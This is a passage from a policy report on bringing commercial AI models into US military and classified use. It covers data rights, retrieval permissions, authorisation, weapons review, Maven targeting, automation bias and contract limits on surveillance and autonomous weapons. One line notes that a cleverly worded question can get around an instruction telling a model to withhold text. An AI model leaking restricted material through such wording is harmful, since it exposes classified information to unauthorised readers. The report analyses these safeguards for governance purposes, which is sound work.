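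The contract should settle who owns the weights of a model trained on classified data. The provider will usually want to keep its rights in the original model, while the government holds the only copy of the changed one. The government might therefore have the weights on its own servers but lose the right to run them when the licence ends. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a guide that the Pentagon published in August 2025 to help contracting officers acquire rights in military AI systems. The department needs its contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade such systems, whether or not the contractors take part in the changes. Before anyone trains a model on classified data, the parties should agree who may do the training, where the resulting model may run, and whether the government may keep using it after the contract ends.

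### How access rights follow a document

Many agencies will do better to leave the weights unchanged and let the model retrieve documents when needed, as Palantir's platform does in the shipping example. This technique, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, also makes it easier to respect limits on who may read each document.

The platform cuts each report into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these in an index. When an analyst asks about a ship, the platform finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. A copied passage doesn't carry the original file's permissions unless somebody builds the index to include them. If the permissions are missing, Claude may draw on a report that the analyst has no right to open, and the analyst will have no reason to suspect a leak.

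Wilcom's remedy is to label every passage with its classification, handling restrictions, source system, compartments and list of permitted readers. The platform must check those labels against the analyst's permissions before the passage reaches the model. Telling Claude not to reveal certain text is a much weaker safeguard, since a cleverly worded question may get around the instruction.

Some agencies instead keep a separate index for each category of data. Wilcom objects that this duplicates material and loses the connections between documents, and favours one index with strict filtering. The argument is fairly convincing when all of a system's data is at one classification level. When the data spans several levels, the argument depends heavily on accurate labels, because one wrong label in a common index exposes a passage that a separate index would have protected. The common index also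 has to run on a network approved for the most sensitive material in it.

Whatever the design, the office that owns the reports should decide who may read them, and the integrator should apply those decisions to the index and update it when they change. For example, an analyst who leaves the unit should lose the ability to query its archive by the next day.

Data owners have less power to refuse access than they used to. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) authorised its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Offices that refuse a request from the AI office have seven days to justify the refusal.

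Fine-tuned weights do not allow this kind of filtering. Once a model has been fine-tuned on a report, anyone who can query the model might extract the report, and the model cannot reliably give one analyst less information than another. An agency that fine-tunes a model on restricted reports should limit access to people authorized to read all of them.

### Clearances and leaks

Anyone who can see classified prompts, outputs, logs or documents needs a clearance at that level and a reason to see the material, so the control map's sight column is a better guide to who needs a clearance than job titles are. In the shipping example, the people who need clearances include Palantir's engineers on the live system, AWS staff who could read stored data, and any Anthropic employee who examines a real failure. Researchers who train the model in San Francisco and receive only rewritten examples don't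 need a clearance for that work.

An integrator can reduce the number further by building and testing on an unclassified replica filled with invented reports. Carroll notes that the replica needs its own authorisation, and that programmes often secure it more strictly than they may need to, because raising the security level halfway through is more disruptive.

A specific party also needs to be responsible for reporting leaks. The White House memorandum includes data "spillage" in its definition of AI incident response, so a summary that reaches the wrong analyst counts as an AI incident even without an attack. The memorandum doesn't assign the duty to report such incidents. Federal rules already require cleared contractors to tell the government when classified information is lost or compromised, but contractors can report only the incidents they notice.

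In the simplest arrangement, whoever notices a leak immediately tells the agency's security office. The integrator then uses its logs to work out which passages reached whom, the host preserves the affected records, and the agency decides what to tell Anthropic. If the cause is in the model, Anthropic needs an unclassified description of the problem.

### When a new version needs fresh authorisation

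A system's documentation describes the system as it was on one date. Under current rules, a programme must document significant changes and may have to submit them for another review, but Carroll finds that "significant" has no precise definition. The manager in the hypothetical drone programme can either install an update and risk objections or leave users without the fix for months.

A *continuous authorisation* removes some of this difficulty. The official approves the process that produces and tests updates, so developers can release them without asking each time. An Air Force software unit, Kessel Run, pioneered the approach in 2018, and the Pentagon published general criteria for it in 2024. It suits Claude less well than ordinary software, whose developers control the code, because Anthropic trains each new model outside the approved process.

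The parties could agree in advance how much review each kind of change needs, based on what it affects. Replacing the model while keeping the same machines, documents and tools leaves the host's controls unchanged, so the official could accept a repeat of the model-specific tests instead of a full review. A new tool or data source changes what the system can reach, so it should go back for a full review.

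The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A static copy of Claude meets that condition more or less automatically. OpenAI's service is harder to judge, because the company says it updates the classifiers itself. The Pentagon and OpenAI should agree in writing whether such updates count as material before one affects an analyst's work.

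### GenAI.mil and the agreements of May 2026

A first connection can be slow even without classified data, as it was for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's largest deployment. The portal, which offers commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The custom version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that this followed months of security testing.

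Nearly seven months passed between the two announcements. That period covers all the work, not only the tests, so it is a poor measure of how long testing takes. It is still a long time for a system limited to unclassified data, at Impact Level 5. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal already had almost 1.7 million users by early July, when Gemini was still nearly the only model on it.

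Claude was absent for a different reason. According to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the Pentagon originally planned to include Claude but dropped the plan during its dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. Claude already had Level 5 authorisation, so passing a security review was not enough to get a model onto the portal.

The main step so far for classified networks is the set of agreements the Pentagon announced in May 2026, which cover Levels 6 and 7. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, named seven of the eight companies on 1 May: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. AWS and Microsoft run accredited clouds, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection is a start-up that makes open models. The Pentagon said it would deploy their technology for "lawful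 operational use".

After a company reaches an agreement of this kind, somebody still has to choose the data, assemble the controls and find an official to accept the risk for each mission. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, as Wei and Shu recommend, but it multiplies the authorisation work unless officials accept each other's assessments. Carroll finds that they often don't, because they want different controls and can't easily see one another's files. Programmes frequently give up and start from scratch.

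### The Barrier Removal Board

The January strategy treats such delays as a military problem. It set up a Barrier Removal Board under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. The Board meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The strategy lists authorisations to operate and testing as "blockers". It also tells the AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and orders that contracts include the "any lawful use" clause.

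The Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. FISMA and section 1521, including its timelines, are statutes, while DoDI 8510.01 is the Pentagon's own policy. On a plain reading, the Board could excuse a programme from much of the instruction's detail, such as a particular test or document, but not from the agency's legal duty to protect its systems. The strategy does not specify how much detail the Board could waive before the agency falls short of that duty.

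Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that a slow department will lose it even if its paperwork is in order. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he called barriers to authorisation and testing "operational risks". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Michael made a similar case, saying the department would match the pace of America's AI industry.

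There is evidence that slow authorisation does harm and can itself weaken security. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes awaited authorisation. An AWS employee said that the long process can keep more secure versions of the company's services out of its classified clouds. These are individual accounts, and Carroll found no official figures on how long authorisations take.

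In an interview with Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, was concerned that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for the checks the Board waives. If the Board excuses a programme from testing its retrieval filters, for instance, nobody has to restrict the archive or watch the logs more closely to compensate. Tillipman also called 30 days an extraordinary pace for a department that spent years building ways to test AI throughout its life, and expects contractors to come under heavy pressure to shorten their schedules.

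Carroll's work suggests that waiving tests may not save the most time. Practitioners told Carroll that a disproportionate share of the time in a first authorisation is lost early on, in finding an official, getting access to the right portal and learning what the official wants. Publishing the officials' areas of authority and their most important controls would shorten that stage without removing any tests. Carroll does not defend the present system, but rejects an earlier proposal to skip compliance work before authorisation, because no financial penalty can undo a leak.

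The Board also makes the control map harder to fill in, because it can waive a requirement while the authorising official still signs for the system and answers for the risk. The strategy doesn't specify whether the official may refuse to sign after a waiver, or whether the Board shares the blame if the data leaks. Five months later, the White House set firmer conditions for a different kind of waiver. Its June memorandum lets agency heads keep certain contracts they would otherwise have to terminate, but only for a defined period of up to a year, with appropriate measures to reduce the risk and a written report within 30 days. The Board could apply the same conditions when it waives a security test, and also record the name of the official who accepts the resulting risk.

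## Approving operational use

Once an authorising official has accepted the security risk and granted an authorisation to operate, the shipping analysts can log in and put questions to Claude. That authorisation does not cover whether the navy may use the answers to choose which ships to board, whether this version of Claude is good enough for that job, or whether a crew should board a particular ship on a given night. Each of those decisions needs a separate approval, given by different people on different evidence.

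### Category, system and action

Approving a *category of use* determines which kinds of task the government may give to AI. Approving a *system* determines whether one product, in one configuration, is lawful and reliable enough for a task in a permitted category. Approving an *action* means that a commander or another official decides to do something on a given day.

| Approval | The question for the cargo ship | Who answers it | On what evidence |
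|---|---|---|---|
| Category of use | May the navy use language models to help choose ships to board? | Legislators, the president, the department's policy office | Law, policy and doctrine |
| System | Is this version of Claude, on this platform and archive, accurate enough for that? | A senior official, after testers and lawyers have reported | Test results and a legal review |
| Action | Should the crew board this ship tonight? | The commander | The reports themselves, the rules of engagement, conditions at sea |

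Claude can confuse two vessels even when its network is secure, and an accurate summary doesn't make it lawful to stop a ship. The three approvals also don't imply one another. A navy may permit AI in boarding decisions and still reject every product it tests, and a commander with an approved tool can read its answer and decide not to stop the ship.

A US national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI and uses that needed extra safeguards. In June 2026, a new White House memorandum rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems. The new memorandum also contains a few general prohibitions, including one on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That wording adds little to existing law, so it leaves open whether a new kind of surveillance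 that no law forbids is permitted.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's most developed procedure for approving a system applies to weapons and is set out in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). In June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. A programme office should therefore check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 procedure before relying on it.

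The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate".

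An autonomous weapon normally needs a senior review before formal development and another before the military fields it. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering carry out the first, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that:

- the design leaves room for human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions;
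- the programme has a plan for testing it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. The reviewers now want to see completed work, including tests in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, operator training and a full legal review. Later changes to the system lead to more testing. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through the process.

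Many weapons never reach the senior reviewers. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some human-supervised defences, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Senior officials can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. That could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or that programmes had designed their weapons to stay outside the definition.

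The directive's 2023 text sets out how to approve a weapon that acts without further intervention, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. People often mistake it for a ban on such weapons. The legal site Lawfare found this misperception both inside and outside the Pentagon, and an official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* seems to repeat it, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy.

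The directive is also only a policy, so its protection depends on who can waive it. On a plain reading, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the senior review, because no statute requires it. Emil Michael, who oversees the Board, also takes part in the first review through his research and engineering post. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review into law. The Board could not then waive it.

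Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the opposite outcome. A week after the White House order, he wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026).

### Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state decides how to organise these legal reviews. Britain is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers at its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out its reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews of weapons under its own rules, including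 Directive 3000.09.

A reviewer asks, for example, whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. One review of a rifle may remain valid for decades, but AI systems change too often for that. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), written by a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that a state must review a system again once its functions change beyond a certain threshold. The state may then need the manufacturer to make further changes, so the supply contract should require the manufacturer to accept repeated reviews and act on the results.

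This fits awkwardly with a commercial language model. A static copy of Claude changes only when officials install a replacement, so reviewers at least know the date of each change. But Anthropic trains its models for many customers and may not want to retrain one to satisfy a military lawyer. The reviewer can more easily restrict the model's use, perhaps by approving it for sorting reports but not for proposing targets.

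The reviewers may also never see the software. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that militaries often acquire AI as a component or an upgrade rather than as a separate item. A new model inside an existing intelligence platform can look like a software purchase, but whether it is also a new "means or method of warfare" depends on how officers use it. They propose that buyers ask early why the military needs the capability and keep enough independent expertise to test the supplier's claims. Under their proposals, a lawyer would be involved before the contract fixes what the supplier has to deliver.

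### The roles in Britain's JSP 936

The British defence ministry's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, covers all AI, from logistics software to weapons. Its first part, a directive published in November 2024, requires each of the ministry's main organisations to appoint a *Responsible AI Senior Officer*, who is accountable for applying the ministry's ethical principles there. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Legal review under Article 36 remains a separate duty.

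The British arrangement has an advantage over Directive 3000.09 for a tool like the one the shipping analysts use. The Pentagon's senior reviewers would never consider the tool because it isn't a weapon. A British project team would still have to assess it and would know which senior officer was responsible. But one officer may have to cover hundreds of projects, as American authorising officials already do. The Responsible AI Senior Officer also has no part in the third approval, because the decision to board a ship or fire on it remains with the chain of command.

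### From a proposed target to a strike in Maven

Target identification puts the most strain on the three approvals. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find targets and other intelligence in large amounts of data using technology companies' AI. Google, the main industrial partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the resulting Maven Smart System as a command and control platform used in many targeting operations. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military. It holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made the system a formal programme of record, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic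 and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

A target generally passes through four stages on such a platform. Suppose a drone has filmed a row of sheds. A vision model marks one object as a probable missile launcher and attaches a score. A language model then searches the reports that mention the place and summarises them, perhaps noting that trucks arrived on Tuesday. Both outputs are only proposals and could be wrong. The vision model may have labelled a water tanker as a launcher, or the summary may have omitted a report that families had moved in.

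The integrator's software then combines the proposals, ranks them and puts them on a map. The ranking is a control point that is easy to overlook. If the screen shows only the twenty highest-scoring objects, officers may never consider the twenty-first, and whoever set the weights has influenced the day's targets without approving any of them. The government should know which criteria determine the ranking and have a right to change them.

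An intelligence officer next checks the object against the original film and other sources, and decides whether to nominate it as a target. Finally, a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, approves or refuses the strike. The commander has to judge whether the tanker is really a launcher, whether it is a military target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

Afterwards the organisations could know very different things:

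| Organisation | What it could know after the strike |
|---|---|
| Provider of a static copy | Only what the government or its contractors report |
| Provider that runs the model as a service | The requests and answers that the contract and clearances let it see, but not the order to strike |
| Integrator | What the models proposed, how the software ranked it and what the screen showed, if the logs exist and the government gives access |
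| Government | All of the above that somebody recorded, plus the order, the film of the strike and any later inquiry |

Even the government's knowledge is incomplete. A log can show that an officer opened the film for nine seconds, but not what the officer concluded from it. The government can keep a language model's prompt, version and answer, but it cannot always explain why the model described an object as it did. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", but for a language model the data is much easier to supply than the logic.

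Public reporting on the 2026 war with Iran covers only part of this chain. Toh and Mullins, citing a Washington Post report of 4 March, write that the Maven Smart System facilitated strikes there. Their article, which argues for reducing the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies, doesn't connect a model's output to any particular strike. Amodei couldn't make that connection either when asked about the strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

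The dispute is mostly about how much the AI decided. Toh and Mullins write that commercial AI is shaping decisions to identify and strike targets. The official who spoke to NOTUS said a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Both accounts could be true if a person approved every strike in Iran from a list that software drew up. Only the military's own records could show how closely anyone checked that list.

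Directive 3000.09 is little help, because an officer who selects each target keeps Maven outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that the software which finds and assigns targets now matters more than the drone which hits them. It proposes that the definition include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition" or running as software. This would be a sensible change for a system that sends drones to attack by itself, but it wouldn't cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, with a person approving each strike. CSIS also writes that the change would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far broader than the definition it proposes. A government that wants targeting software tested before officers rely on it could require the test whether or not it classifies the software as a weapon.

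### How an approval becomes nominal

An officer who has to review 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. With 1,000, the officer has less than 30 seconds for each. The officer still approves every target, and the paperwork looks the same, but the officer no longer has time to watch the footage or read the reports behind the summary.

The most detailed public evidence of cursory human approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this account,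 saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to check each target independently. The figures rest on the testimony of anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot inspect the records to check them.

An older, better-documented case dates from March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the operators believed they were under attack. The British board of inquiry found several causes, including faults in how the system classified targets and in how the aircraft identified itself. It also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This training gave them little reason to use their authority to hold fire.

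*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an algorithm. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Those with none tended to distrust it, and those with more knowledge were better balanced. The participants were members of the public who faced no risk from their mistakes, so the experiment is a weak guide to how an officer behaves in a war. But it suggests that a short training course could increase automation bias.

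A military can measure whether its officers are using their own judgment when they review a model's proposals. The time they spend on each proposal is partial evidence. The share they reject is ambiguous, because a low figure could mean either a good model or careless review. A more revealing test is to insert known mistakes among the proposals during exercises, such as a water tanker labelled as a launcher, and count how many the officers catch. If they catch few, the commander can limit the number of proposals per shift or add reviewers.

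CSIS would object that both remedies slow the force down. It argues that people cannot process the volume of data or match the speed that drone warfare will demand, and notes that a single strike by a small Ukrainian or Russian drone typically occupies three to six people. It also considers indefinite caution a risk in itself while Russia learns from every engagement. The argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a slow decision can be worse than a wrong one. It is weaker for fixed targets such as a row of sheds, which will usually still be there in an hour.

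### Who should fix the permitted categories

Both company chiefs at the centre of the 2026 dispute said the third approval did not belong to their companies. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the Department of War "makes military decisions", not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A few days later Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff much the same. Anthropic wanted to exclude two categories of use in advance. Excluding a category is not fully separate from deciding on individual operations, because a filter that enforces the limit blocks individual requests, possibly during an operation. A company that runs such a filter can therefore affect an action without intending to decide on it.

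The Pentagon's case for setting the categories itself starts from command authority. Commanders answer to a secretary and a president whom voters can replace, and a company's executives don't. On this view, officers responsible for an operation should be free to choose any lawful means of carrying it out. The law already limits them, and obeying it is the government's job. Emil Michael said bluntly that the military's rules cannot be left "in the hands of one private company". Rozenshtein (2026), a critic of the Pentagon's tactics, grants much of this argument in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly.

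The premise that existing law is enough is weak. Amodei notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts could once have read only a fraction of this material, but a language model can assemble it into a picture of anyone's life. Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. The Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress, not a supplier, should close the gap. But then the democratic mandate belongs to Congress at least as much as to the Pentagon, and until Congress acts, the only protection for the people in those records is whatever the supplier insists on.

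Anthropic's case has two premises, which support different limits. The first, which Amodei also put to Michael, is that a provider knows where its model fails. In his February statement, Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. A limit based on this premise should lapse when the model improves. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, notes that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely set safety standards and operating limits for what they sell. This makes the F-35 comparison less helpful to the Pentagon.

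The second premise is that a company is free to decline a sale. Anthropic objects to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would make such surveillance worse. Castro and Rozenshtein both accept that a company may refuse to sell for such uses, as long as the government may buy elsewhere.

The Pentagon's best reply to the first premise is that understanding a model doesn't mean understanding a mission. Its own testers can measure how often Claude mistakes a tanker for a launcher, and its officers know the consequences of hesitating. Against the second premise, Rozenshtein observes that a company's refusal can't constrain the government, which will get an unrestricted model from another company. The May 2026 agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" largely support this. He also asks those who sympathise with Anthropic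 to imagine a later administration whose supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. They would presumably want that administration to be able to drop the supplier.

Rozenshtein argues for legislation because only a statute would survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public may learn about their use. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports technology companies, largely agrees. He would keep built-in safeguards as a backstop and leave the Pentagon the final say over lawful use, because he expects everyone to treat a limit as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it. Both assume that Congress can agree on rules, word them precisely enough to be binding, and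 find out whether the military follows them.

The Senate committee's draft is a fair test of those assumptions. It largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so the two parties could agree at that stage. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and that the Pentagon keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also bar the military, without exception, from using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not.

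Other parts of the draft are looser. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, so it would do least about surveillance, the limit that testing cannot resolve. The draft was only a committee's text, and in October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the final bill.

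Legislators also depend on executive branch officials to apply their rules. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

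## Writing the division of control into contracts

Congress has not settled what the military may do with commercial AI, so most of the limits come from agreements between the government and individual companies. Tillipman, a law professor, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She objects that these agreements bind only the parties that sign them and lack the public deliberation behind a statute. Their effect also depends on details that the news rarely covers, such as which type of contract the parties chose and whether a term in one contract is repeated in the next.

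### Three ways to buy a model

Most federal purchases of AI are ordinary commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Part 12 restricts how far an agency may depart from customary market terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, another article by Tillipman, explains that the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are therefore the starting point. An agency that wants broader rights has to negotiate for them and often has to pay more. On this account, Anthropic did nothing unusual by limiting the use of its product, whatever the merits of the two limits it chose.

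Many agencies have even less room to bargain. If they add an AI feature such as Microsoft's Copilot to software they already license, the existing licence usually governs it. If they order through the Schedule, a catalogue of agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated in advance, they get the terms GSA accepted. Part 15 of the FAR lets an agency negotiate tailored terms, but the process is slow and agencies often avoid it for AI.

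An *other transaction agreement* falls outside the FAR. The Pentagon used this form in July 2025 for its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The FAR's standard clauses don't apply, so the parties negotiate their own terms, which can include wide rights for the government or limits set by the company.

The choice between a FAR contract and an other transaction matters most in a dispute. Under many FAR contracts, the government can order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience. The Contract Disputes Act lets the contractor seek compensation, but the contractor usually has to keep working while its claim proceeds. The Act doesn't cover other transactions, though the parties can choose to copy its procedures into their agreement.

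A provider whose model reaches the government inside an integrator's product may have no contract with the government for that deployment. Its rights come from a commercial agreement with the integrator, and the government's come from a separate contract that the provider may never have read.

| | Commercial purchase under the FAR | Other transaction agreement | Model inside an integrator's product |
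|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the usage terms | The vendor's standard terms, unless the agency negotiates others | Whatever the parties write | The provider's agreement with the integrator, then the integrator's contract with the government |
| How the government gets wider rights | Asks the vendor, and often pays | Negotiates them at the start | Asks the integrator, which may need the provider's consent |
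| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act, usually for money and after the event | Only the process the parties agreed | Separately under each contract |

### How a usage limit disappears between three contracts

Suppose a provider forbids using its model for mass surveillance of Americans. It licenses the model to a cloud host, the host licenses it to an integrator, and the integrator sells a finished system to the navy.

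| Contract | Wording on surveillance | Who has promised what |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and host | The host will not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans and will bind its customers to the same limit | The host, for itself and for what it puts in its next contract |
| Host and integrator | The integrator will not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans | The integrator, for its own conduct only |
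| Integrator and navy | The navy may use the system for any lawful purpose | The navy has promised only to obey the law |

A navy analyst then loads phone-location records bought from a data broker and asks the model to trace every American who visited a certain port last year. If that search is legal, the navy hasn't broken any promise. The integrator can argue that its own staff did not run the search. The host can show that it bound its customer to the limit, as the provider required. The provider has a contract only with the host, and if it supplied a static copy of the model, it won't know about the search.

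The second contract repeated the ban but not the duty to pass it on, so the limit went no further. For a flow-down to work, every contract in the chain must include both the ban and the duty, and the government must promise in the last one to respect the limit. Getting that promise is the hardest step, since the government may refuse. The provider could forbid the integrator to deliver the model until the government accepts the limit, or could ask the government for a short direct agreement.

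Contractual duties can also fail to bind the model provider. The law firm Baker Botts describes a company with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. An early draft of GSA's AI clause would have made that company answer for its much larger AI supplier by certifying that the supplier complied with every provision. But the company's only agreement with the supplier was a set of click-through terms it had no power to negotiate.

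### The order to allow "any lawful use"

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set a 180-day deadline, which expired in early July, for putting standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract that procures AI services. On a plain reading, this covers integrators' contracts as well as providers'. So an integrator that has accepted a provider's usage limit can't safely sell the Pentagon "any lawful use" of that provider's model. It has to get the limit waived, switch models or promise rights it doesn't have.

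The strategy also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. That goes slightly beyond the text, since technical safeguards such as classifiers are not themselves usage policies, but it fits the strategy's purpose. An analyst whose lawful request fails has the same problem whether the cause is a contract or a filter.

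What an "any lawful use" clause permits changes with the law, even if nobody amends the contract. If Congress prohibits a use, the clause stops permitting it, and if Congress or the courts loosen a rule, the clause permits more. Tillipman observes that once "any lawful use" is the baseline in negotiations, a company has to justify every form of oversight it wants to add.

### Three companies and the same two subjects

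Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all negotiated with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the wording came out differently each time.

Anthropic asked for exceptions to lawful use that would bar mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even where the government considered them legal. According to Tillipman, Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts had never included either use.

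OpenAI published part of its February agreement with the Pentagon, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under those same rules. No one may use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

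Critics attacked the surveillance wording, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal data bought commercially. This wording addresses Amodei's complaint about purchased records more directly than the first version did.

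Google's classified agreement of April 2026 is not public. The Information first reported its terms, which Reuters could not verify. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement covers "all lawful use". According to PYMNTS, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* adds that Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

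| | Anthropic's two exclusions | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March amendment | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the limit | Each side, then whoever settles disputes under the contract | The Pentagon first | The Pentagon first, but the text records its understanding | The Pentagon; Google has no veto |
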